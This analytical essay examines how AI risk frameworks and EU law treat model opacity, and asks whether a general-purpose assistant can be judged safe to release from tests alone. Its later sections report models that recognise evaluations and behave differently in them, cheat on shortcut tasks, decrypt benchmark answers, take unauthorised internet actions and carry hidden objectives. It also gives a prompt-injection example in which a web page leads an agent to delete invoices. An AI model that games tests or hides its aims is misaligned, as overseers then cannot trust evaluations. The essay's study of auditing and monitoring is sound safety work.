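In its entry on training data transparency, IBM points out that having access to the data is not enough if nobody recorded how people cleaned, modified or generated it. The engineers who built the assistant in the earlier example might have every document used to train it and still not know that a contractor had rewritten most of the examples of dangerous requests in one style. That rewriting could explain why the assistant recognises dangerous requests by their phrasing.

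IBM gives nearly the same reason for concern in all four output entries: users, model validators and auditors will find the model difficult to understand and trust. Validators check a model before a company relies on it, so this wording covers the release decision better than the MIT definition does. IBM also warns that wrong explanations may lead to too much trust, which would probably fall under overreliance in the MIT taxonomy.

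No entry describes a model that passes its tests for the wrong reasons. The closest is "Unrepresentative risk testing", which concerns test inputs that differ from real ones, but IBM lists it separately and doesn't link it to opacity. The board member's question involves both unrepresentative tests and opacity. If the test requests share phrasing that real requests lack, the scores are misleading, and engineers who can't inspect the network have to guess which new phrasings to try.

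IBM has since added entries for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks as well as producing text. Golpayegani and colleagues list "agentic" as a fifth category of the atlas, alongside training data, inference, output and non-technical risks. IBM's *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI* (2025) extends the entry on outputs to actions. Explanations, "lineage and trace information" and source attribution for these actions may be hard or impossible to get. IBM's *Lack of AI agent transparency risk for AI* (2025) covers missing documentation and a lack of insight into an agent's inner workings and its interactions with other agents, tools and resources.

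Suppose the assistant deletes a folder of invoices. The lineage of this action might include a message from the user, a web page the assistant read, a note from another agent and a call to a file-management tool. A good log would record all of these, and might reveal that the web page contained an instruction to delete invoices. But it would not show why the assistant followed the web page instead of the user. The entry on untraceable actions therefore combines a problem that ordinary engineering can mostly solve with one that still needs research.

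IBM labels both agent entries as risks amplified by agentic AI rather than new ones, which seems right. The same network can produce an answer or a deletion that nobody can explain, but people can read the answer before they act on it, while the deletion may take effect before anyone reviews it.

### China's explainability risk

China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, gives opacity a more prominent place in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework divides risks into those inherent in AI and those that arise in its applications, and it lists "Risks of explainability" first among the inherent risks, before bias, robustness and model theft.

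TC260 writes that deep-learning algorithms have complex internal workings, and that their "black-box or grey-box inference process" leads to "unpredictable and untraceable outputs". When something goes wrong, it is therefore hard to correct the outputs quickly or to trace their origins and hold someone accountable.

This wording is closer to an engineer's concerns than the MIT definition is, because it omits users' trust and starts with the difficulty of fixing faults. It also explains how opacity causes that difficulty. As in Steimers and Schneider's similar claim, though, "unpredictable" describes what people can work out in advance, not how consistently the network behaves.

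TC260 also lists technical measures for each group of risks. Developers and others should "constantly" improve explainability and predictability, and provide clear explanations of a system's internal structure, reasoning and results that accurately reflect how it produces outcomes. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would not meet this demanding standard, because it described carrying the one when the network had computed the sum another way.

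However, it is weak as a requirement because TC260 sets no level of explainability that a system must reach before release. A company could improve explainability slightly every year and still release networks it barely understands. TC260 assigns the technical measures jointly to developers, service providers and users of AI systems, but a user can do very little about a network's internal structure.

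TC260's framework treats poor explainability as a risk and transparency as a remedy, while the MIT team combined the lack of either in a single subdomain. TC260's measures for risks from AI systems include disclosing the principles, capacities, uses and safety risks of AI products. The system risks it lists are backdoors and other defects, insecure computing infrastructure and disrupted supply chains, and lack of disclosure is not among them.

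TC260 places the danger of AI becoming uncontrollable much further down, among the ethical risks of applications. It does not connect this danger to explainability, although people who can't predict a system's outputs will presumably also find it harder to control. The MIT coding has no field for this connection either. PromptRiskDB's entry, *Risks from models and algorithms (Risks of explainability)*, records only that AI causes the risk unintentionally and that its timing is "other". The timing code is reasonable because TC260 writes that safety risks exist at every stage from design to maintenance.

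The framework is not legally binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 a governance "toolbox" and the groundwork for more detailed rules.

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version keeps the overall structure, refines the classification of risks and introduces principles for grading them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe TC260's scheme as dividing risks into endogenous, application and derivative risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, policy researchers Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in China's new standards roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

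Officials who grade risks by the damage they could do will find opacity hard to grade, because the damage an opaque network could do depends almost entirely on what people use it for. The same network might deserve a low grade when it writes birthday cards and a high one when it helps run a power grid.

### Two catalogues that separate sources from outcomes

Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) wrote *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* to help the people who draft standards for general-purpose AI. They list sources of risk together with measures for managing them, so they don't have to argue that opacity hurts anyone by itself.

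Their catalogue also deals more directly than most with explanations that mislead. It includes explanations that conceal a model's biases, similar to those Slack, Hilgard and colleagues produced by fooling LIME and SHAP. It also lists models whose answers are inconsistent with their written chain of thought. An auditor using the catalogue would have reason to test explanations as well as check that they exist.

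Gipiškis and colleagues also list the misuse of interpretability techniques as a risk. Someone who finds the part of a downloadable model that produces refusals can disable it. A framework that lists only the lack of interpretability will miss risks like this, which come from understanding a model better. Such risks are a reason to take care in publishing some results, but they hardly justify developers remaining ignorant of their own models.

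*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) reviews the literature on systemic risks, meaning those that could affect society on a large scale. It identifies 13 categories of risk, such as loss of control, environmental harm and structural discrimination, and 50 sources that contribute to them. Opacity is not one of the 13 categories, but it fits naturally among the sources, since the main ones include gaps in people's knowledge and difficulties in recognising harm.

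Opacity could contribute to a risk on this scale. If 20 banks of equal size each build their own model for assessing loans, a hidden flaw in one model affects about a twentieth of the applicants. If all 20 banks license the same network, the flaw affects every applicant, and the banks can't discover it by comparing their results.

The MIT team filed three items from Gipiškis and colleagues and two from Uuk and colleagues under 7.4, where they are no longer labelled as sources of risk. The same happened to Steimers and Schneider's item. Uuk co-wrote the repository paper with Slattery and eight others, so the label was probably lost because the team had to combine 74 schemes, not because it misunderstood his work.

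### A category for auditors

The Eticas taxonomy of July 2026 has a top-level category for transparency and explainability. Galdon Clavell and colleagues define it as the risk that AI systems operate "without adequate explanation of their functioning, decision rationale, or performance", which limits stakeholders' understanding and accountability. An earlier version, Eticas' *Transparency & Explainability*, described the risk as people being unable to understand how a system works, what it does or why it produces particular outputs, which "undermines informed consent, impedes oversight, and erodes trust".

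The earlier definition seems better for safety because an auditor applying it has to check whether people understand the system. Under the newer one, the auditor can instead check whether someone has supplied an adequate explanation, so the result depends heavily on what counts as adequate. A fluent account of the assistant's refusals might satisfy a customer even if no engineer could say whether it was true.

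The category has two sub-groups. Explainability covers technical interpretability, the reasons for decisions and the importance of different inputs. Communication and Disclosure covers what a company tells users, including a system's capabilities and limits. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate the two because they serve different purposes and need different assessment methods. This avoids some of the confusion that a single broad category would cause. Missing technical documents and audit trails fall under a separate category, Governance.

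However, Eticas has not yet extended its testing method to this category. The method covers bias and fairness, privacy, reliability, security and misuse, and governance. An auditor can test for leaks of personal data by running a test many times and counting the leaks. There is no equally obvious way to measure opacity, because the auditor would first need to know what a correct explanation looks like. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that a taxonomy works mainly as a glossary if nobody can turn it into tests, and their own entry on opacity is still closer to a definition than a usable test.

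The timing labels could also cause a team to miss the category when filtering the list for risks to assess before deployment. Eticas labels risks by the stage at which they appear or at which people can best assess them, and the earlier version labels the whole category "post processing", which covers deployment, inference and monitoring. A team that missed the category could release the assistant without anyone having asked what the engineers understand about its refusals.

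### Why many lists leave opacity out

A document with no entry in 7.4 may still cover opacity, because the MIT coders filed each entry under only one subdomain. The AIR 2024 taxonomy has no entry there, yet Galdon Clavell and colleagues found at least one close or exact match in it for their transparency category. Their category includes disclosure to users, so the matching entry could be about telling people that they are dealing with AI, not about understanding a network.

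Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish four ways of organising a framework: by what can go wrong, by stage of development, by the source of risk, or by ethical principles. These groupings do not predict very well which frameworks list opacity. They put AIR 2024, which has no category for it, in the same group as the MIT taxonomy and their own, which both have one. Whether a framework lists opacity seems to depend more on whether it includes properties of a system or only damage, forbidden uses and bad outputs.

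Abercrombie and colleagues list only harms, "as distinguished from causes or risks". They define a harm as damage to third parties resulting from the use of a system, and sort harms into nine types, including physical, psychological, financial and environmental. They did this partly to make the taxonomy independent of any particular technology. Opacity is a property of the technology, so leaving it out is consistent with listing only harms.

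The paper does discuss opacity in its introduction, which says that the workings of some systems, notably deep neural networks, remain opaque, partly because of inadequate explainability, and that this can make harms difficult to identify and evaluate. The paper thus treats opacity as a reason a list of harms may be incomplete. Suppose a welfare office uses an opaque system that wrongly cuts someone's benefits, and the opacity keeps officials from noticing the error for a year. An annotator using the paper's scheme could record a financial harm and a violation of rights, but would have no harm type for the opacity.

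The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues also sorts risks mainly by their effects, and it leaves opacity out for a similar reason. For example, false medical advice from a language model is classified by the harm to the patient, whether or not anyone understands the model.

Opacity fits even less well into benchmarks of harmful content. *AILuminate* (Ghosh et al., 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI. The benchmark has 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate and suicide. Testers send prompts from each category to a system, and automated evaluators judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. The system's grade depends on how many responses break them.

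Grading a model's responses can reveal instructions for a weapon, but not whether anyone understands the model that wrote them. Two assistants that both break the rules in 1% of their responses would get the same grade, even if engineers could explain every refusal by one and none by the other. This limit is sensible for a test of outputs, but it means a good grade is not an answer to the board member's question.

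AIR 2024 leaves out opacity mainly because its entries come from laws and company policies, and many of those policies restrict what customers may do with a model. A company can forbid customers to write malware or impersonate officials, but forbidding them to use a model that its own engineers don't understand would make little sense, since this would rule out every model it sells. Some of the laws contain transparency rules, but these specify what companies must provide and do not name opacity as a danger.

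*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) groups risks by how a catastrophe could come about: malicious use, competition between developers or countries, accidents in organisations, or AI systems that escape human control. Opacity could contribute to most of these without being a separate route to catastrophe. Outside its list of risks, the paper recommends transparency research because a better view of models' inner workings would let people identify problems sooner. This treats opacity as a missing safeguard, which fits the paper's scheme well.

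A count of frameworks with an opacity entry would therefore exclude the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, even though they want more research on the problem, and include a framework with only one vague line about users' trust.

### Duties in European law

The EU's AI Act deals with opacity mainly by placing duties on companies. Articles 13, 14 and 86 concern high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

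Suppose a bank buys such a system from a software company, which the Act calls the provider. Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that its operation is transparent enough for the bank to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The bank's staff should be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop the system.

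Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For example, an applicant can ask for these explanations from a bank that refuses her a loan. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Galdon Clavell and colleagues regard it as narrower and more practical than the disputed right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

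None of these articles requires anyone to understand a network's weights. The bank might tell the applicant that the system gave her 43 points out of 100, that staff normally refuse anyone below 50, and that missed payments lowered her score. She could probably check the first two statements against the bank's records. The third may come from an explanation tool, and the bank might not know whether it is true. A clear explanation can still be wrong, so a court may eventually have to decide whether a "meaningful" explanation must also accurately describe how the system reached its result.

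The Act also leaves other terms open. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that regulations give evaluators little guidance on how to turn broad obligations into things they can measure. European standards bodies are writing technical specifications, which may clarify how much transparency is enough.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, Articles 13, 14 and 86 were all due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in May 2026. Under that agreement, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter from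 the postponed requirements, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so it may be of little practical use to applicants before December 2027.

These articles would help the board member little, because a general-purpose assistant does not count as high-risk just because it is powerful. The Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, and further ones for the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a part of the code drafted under independent experts, covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting for models with systemic risk.

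The chapter names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A lack of appropriate explainability or transparency is not one of them, but an appendix lists it among the sources of systemic risk, which also include access to tools, weak human oversight and the number of users. Developers are supposed to consider these sources when they identify the risks their model could pose.

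This is a reasonable place to put opacity. The board member can ask how the engineers' inability to explain the assistant's refusals affected the company's estimates of, for example, chemical weapons risk, and the company should be able to show this. But the code does not set a minimum level of understanding that a developer must reach before releasing a model. A company could acknowledge that it doesn't know why the assistant refuses, judge the remaining risk acceptable based on its tests, and release the assistant.

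Most of the risk lists do not specify who should act on an entry about opacity, though the law usually does. Where a framework does not assign the task, the last column of the table lists the people best placed to act.

| Framework | Wording or content | Kind of item | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, "Unexplainable output" | Explanations may be "difficult, imprecise, or not possible to obtain" | Property of outputs that limits understanding and trust | The company deploying the model, which chooses its response |
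| IBM, "Lack of model transparency" | Poor documentation and no insight into inner workings | Missing information and missing understanding | Developers, for documentation; researchers, for the rest |
| IBM, "Unexplainable and untraceable actions" | An agent's actions lack explanations or traces | The same problem extended to actions | Developers and operators of agents |
| TC260, version 1.0 | Black-box or grey-box inference gives "unpredictable and untraceable outputs" | Risk inherent in the technology | Developers, service providers and users |
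| Gipiškis and colleagues | Includes explanations that hide biases and written reasoning that doesn't match answers | Source of risk | Developers, with help from standards bodies |
| Uuk and colleagues | Gaps in knowledge contribute to large-scale risks | Source of systemic risk | Not assigned |
| Eticas | Systems operate "without adequate explanation" | Risk category for audits | Auditors assess it; the audited company responds |
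| Hendrycks and colleagues | No entry; research on transparency is a recommendation | Missing safeguard | Researchers and those who fund them |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret output | Legal duty | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee, interpret, override and stop the system | Legal duty | Provider, with staff at the deployer doing the overseeing |
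| AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision | Individual right | Deployer |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Lack of appropriate explainability or transparency | Source of systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models who sign the code |

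## Whether a model can be judged safe for release without understanding it

Under the EU's code of practice, a company may release the assistant without knowing why it refuses dangerous requests. People who call this a safety failure usually give their argument in a shortened form. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. A developer should release a model only if it has good grounds to expect safe behaviour, including in situations it has not tested.
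2. For a powerful model with many users, behavioural evaluation (testing a model by its outputs and actions) does not supply enough of those grounds.
3. Understanding how the model produces its behaviour would supply some of what is missing.
4. Present methods give developers only part of that understanding.
5. A developer that releases such a model today therefore falls short of what safety requires.

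The conclusion does not quite follow, because monitoring, filters or a gradual release might provide the missing grounds for judging the model safe without anyone understanding its internals. Even if it did follow, a company could have reasons for release that outweigh the shortfall in safety, just as a hospital may use an imperfect scanner because its patients would otherwise have none.

Few people would dispute that a developer needs good grounds for releasing something that can injure people. The disagreement is over how much tests can establish about a model's safety, and whether interpretability is the best way to establish what tests can't.

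### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the company runs 10,000 tests on the assistant, drawn at random from the kinds of requests that people will send after release, and the assistant passes every one. If it really fails a fraction p of the time, and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of 10,000 passes in a row is

(1 − p)^10,000

A high failure rate would make such a run very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance falls to 5%, which happens at about

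p = 3 / 10,000

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If people use the assistant 100 million times a day, the bound allows for

100,000,000 × 3 / 10,000 = 30,000 failures a day

The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000 failures a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take about 300 million tests without a failure. A company could perhaps automate that many, but it would also need a grader reliable enough to detect a single failure among them.

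The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous and has the unusual wording that gets past the assistant's refusals. The public would send 1,000 of these a day, but a random sample of 10,000 requests would have only about a 10% chance of including one. If the company's staff write the tests in their own style, the wording might never come up, however many tests they write.

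Good testers try to think of requests that will make the model fail, which finds more failures than random sampling for the same effort. But if they find none, the company still can't estimate how often the model will fail in public use, because nobody knows how the testers' requests compare with the public's.

One objection is that regulators license medicines without knowing how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-20th century, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism. Regulators accept this because a trial is a good test of something narrow, the effect of a fixed dose of one substance on patients who resemble those who will take it. Even so, if nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the formula above gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its rate. This is one reason regulators keep collecting reports after a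 drug goes on sale.

The comparison with medicines shows that it can be acceptable to release a product without understanding it. A network that only reads postcodes on envelopes is rather like a medicine, and testing it on a large sample of real envelopes would be enough. A general-purpose assistant is much less like one, because people will give it tasks its testers never thought of, and files and tools they never saw. It may also detect that it is being tested.

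### Tests that the model recognises

Some models now recognise tests very well. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a test and decrypted the answers. In an ability test, this inflates the score. In a safety test, the worry is that a model will behave well only because it recognises the test.

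Models' recognition that they are being tested, called evaluation awareness, has become more common. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

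Counting such remarks misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always verbalise it. To look for unspoken signs of awareness, the company's researchers used a tool that turns a network's internal numbers into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they found such signs 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was under 1% in real conversations from users who had let the company train on their data.

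If recognition made 26% of the 10,000 tests worthless, 7,400 would remain, and the bound on the failure rate would rise only from 3 to about 4 in 10,000, or 40,000 failures a day. The loss would matter more if the recognised tests were the important ones, which seems likely because a staged plot to blackmail an engineer looks more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does.

Recognising a test also matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high,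 up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay criticises Anthropic, with some justification, for giving little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without a better estimate, readers cannot correct the audit results for the effect of awareness.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, was given a task with a tempting shortcut, and some prompts included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). A drop as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to turn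 a failing grade into a pass, but the work took a couple of days and the figures come from one artificial task, so they should not be applied to the model's behaviour in general.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models making worse choices in safety tests than in comparable real use. The agents were working on long tasks that involved a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and a correct explanation moved them in the opposite direction from a wrong one. The models with the largest gaps most often misjudged, in their written remarks, what the test was about.

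The two results may be compatible. The line added in the Fable experiment revealed both that the model was being tested and that the test measured behaviour. A model with this information can avoid the shortcut, but one that mistakes the test for one of speed or persistence might proceed despite a warning it would have respected in ordinary work.

A gap in either direction between an assistant's behaviour in tests and in real use is a problem for a company deciding whether to release it. If tests make the assistant look worse than it is, engineers may spend months correcting behaviour that no customer would have seen. OpenAI is sensibly starting to track the gap directly, but the method needs comparable decisions from real use, so it works best for common situations and for models that people already use.

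The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has faced the same ambiguity. In a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute replayed the scenario for its October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were in a test. They may be better behaved or only better at spotting tests, and their actions alone do not show which.

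### What auditors gain from looking inside

Researchers could tell some of these possibilities apart if they could see whether a model was treating a situation as a test, or what it was aiming at. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how well auditors can uncover a model's aim. They trained a model with a secret aim of pleasing the automatic graders that score models during training, even where the graders supposedly gave higher scores for silly reasons, such as chocolate in a recipe. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send it messages as a customer would, did not.

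The experiment is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for the value of interpretability. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, and Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the data that caused it. A real model might have learned a bad aim from very few examples, or from nothing an auditor could identify.

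Anthropic's researchers have since repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor and without the training data. They used the tool that turns internal numbers into text, a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two further copies of the model under study. At some point in a text, the researchers record the model's activations, the list of numbers h that one layer passes to the next. One copy, the verbalizer, takes h and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the original numbers, producing a guess ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error

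‖h − ĥ‖²

The reasoning is that a description good enough to recover the activations must contain much of the information in them. The paper's tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

That formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle end up with a code that people can't read. The researchers discourage this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language. In one check of the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added those to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, which shows that the description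 had some connection to what the model did next but was incomplete.

In the auditing exercise, the agent equipped with this tool found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, the agent succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but it would not reassure the board member much. Say the engineers think there is a 10% chance that their assistant has a hidden motive. If an audit finds such a motive 15% of the time when there is one, and never raises a false alarm, then after an audit that finds nothing the chance is still

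(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%

An audit that worked 90% of the time would bring it down to about 1%.

The exercise may understate how useful an audit is, because the auditor wins only by naming the one motivation behind dozens of odd habits. Before a real release, an auditor who noticed one of those habits, such as the chocolate, but could not explain it would still have a reason to delay. The exercise may also overstate an audit's usefulness, because the researchers had planted the motivation and knew there was something to find.

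Anthropic already uses interpretability methods in deciding whether its models are safe to release. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, researchers dampened internal patterns associated with artificial scenarios and found that the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar procedure for Mythos Preview in 2026, in which Anthropic searched the model's activations for unstated awareness of being tested and studied the effects of suppressing it. This comes fairly close to measuring how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. However, suppressing a pattern can disturb other parts of the network, so the extra misbehaviour does not always show how the model would normally behave.

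The most practical success involved a minor fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating weak clues as evidence that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. Tests had already shown that the model switched languages, but examining its internals helped explain why and gave the engineers something specific to repair.

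Interpretability analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive while it was taking them. An engineer would handle this differently from ignorance, because adding another rule does little when the model already recognises the rule it is breaking.

The tools can also produce false confidence. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions sometimes include false details, and one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Anyone can check such a claim against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the tool's readings of evaluation awareness against the truth, though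 the readings fall when they rewrite a test to be more realistic.

A developer can reduce this danger by following up an alarming description from an inspection with further tests, and by giving a reassuring one very little weight until someone has shown that the method finds the faults in question when they exist.

### How much of a network researchers can read

Some leading interpretability researchers have become less ambitious. Much of the field's hope had rested on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activity into simpler features. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers based on these features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, including on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

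That May, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued in an essay that interpretability would not reliably find deception in very capable models and should be one imperfect defence among several. In December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues described a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by results. Anthropic's team has similarly moved from aiming mainly at a full understanding of how networks work to prioritising research that could help safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

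These doubts support the claim that present methods give only partial understanding. They also make it less plausible that waiting would solve the problem, since a company that held a model back until somebody understood it completely might wait forever. A developer could more usefully ask whether it can learn enough to settle a specific doubt, such as the one about phrasing.

Work in late 2026 has made researchers more hopeful about reading networks directly. For years, most of them thought that single neurons were a poor place to look. One well-known neuron reacted to pictures of both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks without enough neurons pack unrelated ideas into the same ones. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to untangle the network before studying it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues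 that researchers had largely misread the evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when their positive and negative activity is counted separately, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The new estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself". Someone who had not watched it develop might have counted two unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on any single score.

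Other researchers have found supporting evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown that describing a model's computation takes no more active neurons than active sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model added the name "John" both when the text was about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it was about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron's effect is easy to describe because it adds the same name in both cases.

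In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the main part of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison.

An auditor would still have a large number of neurons to read. In the layers that Tigges and colleagues studied, the model needed 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 neurons to process one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model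 to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold.

Knowing what each neuron does is also different from knowing what the whole network will do. A person could learn every word in a contract and still miss that two clauses conflict. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers originally wanted interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, and questions whether the new results serve that purpose. If researchers base their descriptions of neurons on ordinary text, those descriptions may fail on the same requests that ordinary tests leave out.

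The best evidence that neurons can help with a release decision comes from practical trials. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours trained into a model. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had in DeepMind's test. The researchers also studied "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide knowledge about cyberattacks instead of removing it.

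A company that relied on behavioural tests could easily get this wrong. It might ask the treated model a thousand questions about cyberattacks, get a thousand useless answers and conclude that the knowledge was gone. An attacker might later find a way to bring it back. Inspecting the network can provide evidence about whether the knowledge is gone that the test score does not, even if nobody understands the network as a whole.

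### Monitoring and gradual release

A company does not have to settle everything before release, because it can start with a few users, watch what happens and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant first goes to 1% of users, who use it a million times a day. If it fails 3 times in 10,000, there will be 300 failures on the first day, and even if users report only one in ten, the company will receive 30 complaints. If ten days, or ten million uses, pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate falls to 3 in ten million, or 30 failures a day once everyone has access.

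This is much better evidence than the original 10,000 tests. It comes from real users, who word requests in ways that testers would not, and models seldom seem to respond to ordinary use as if it were a test. For most of the assistant's jobs, careful testing followed by a gradual release is probably enough, and the company would gain little by waiting to better understand how the network drafts emails.

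But the calculation works only if somebody notices the failures. A customer will complain about a folder that disappears, but not about receiving the instructions for a toxic gas that they wanted. The company would have to find that failure itself by monitoring conversations. If the monitor learned to recognise dangerous requests from the same examples as the assistant, it could miss the same phrasing the assistant missed.

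Combining safeguards helps less than it seems to when they share a weakness. If the assistant wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 1% of dangerous answers, together they let through

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

provided that their mistakes are independent. If the same unusual wording fools both, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. Engineers who understood what each one responds to would have a better idea of which figure to use.

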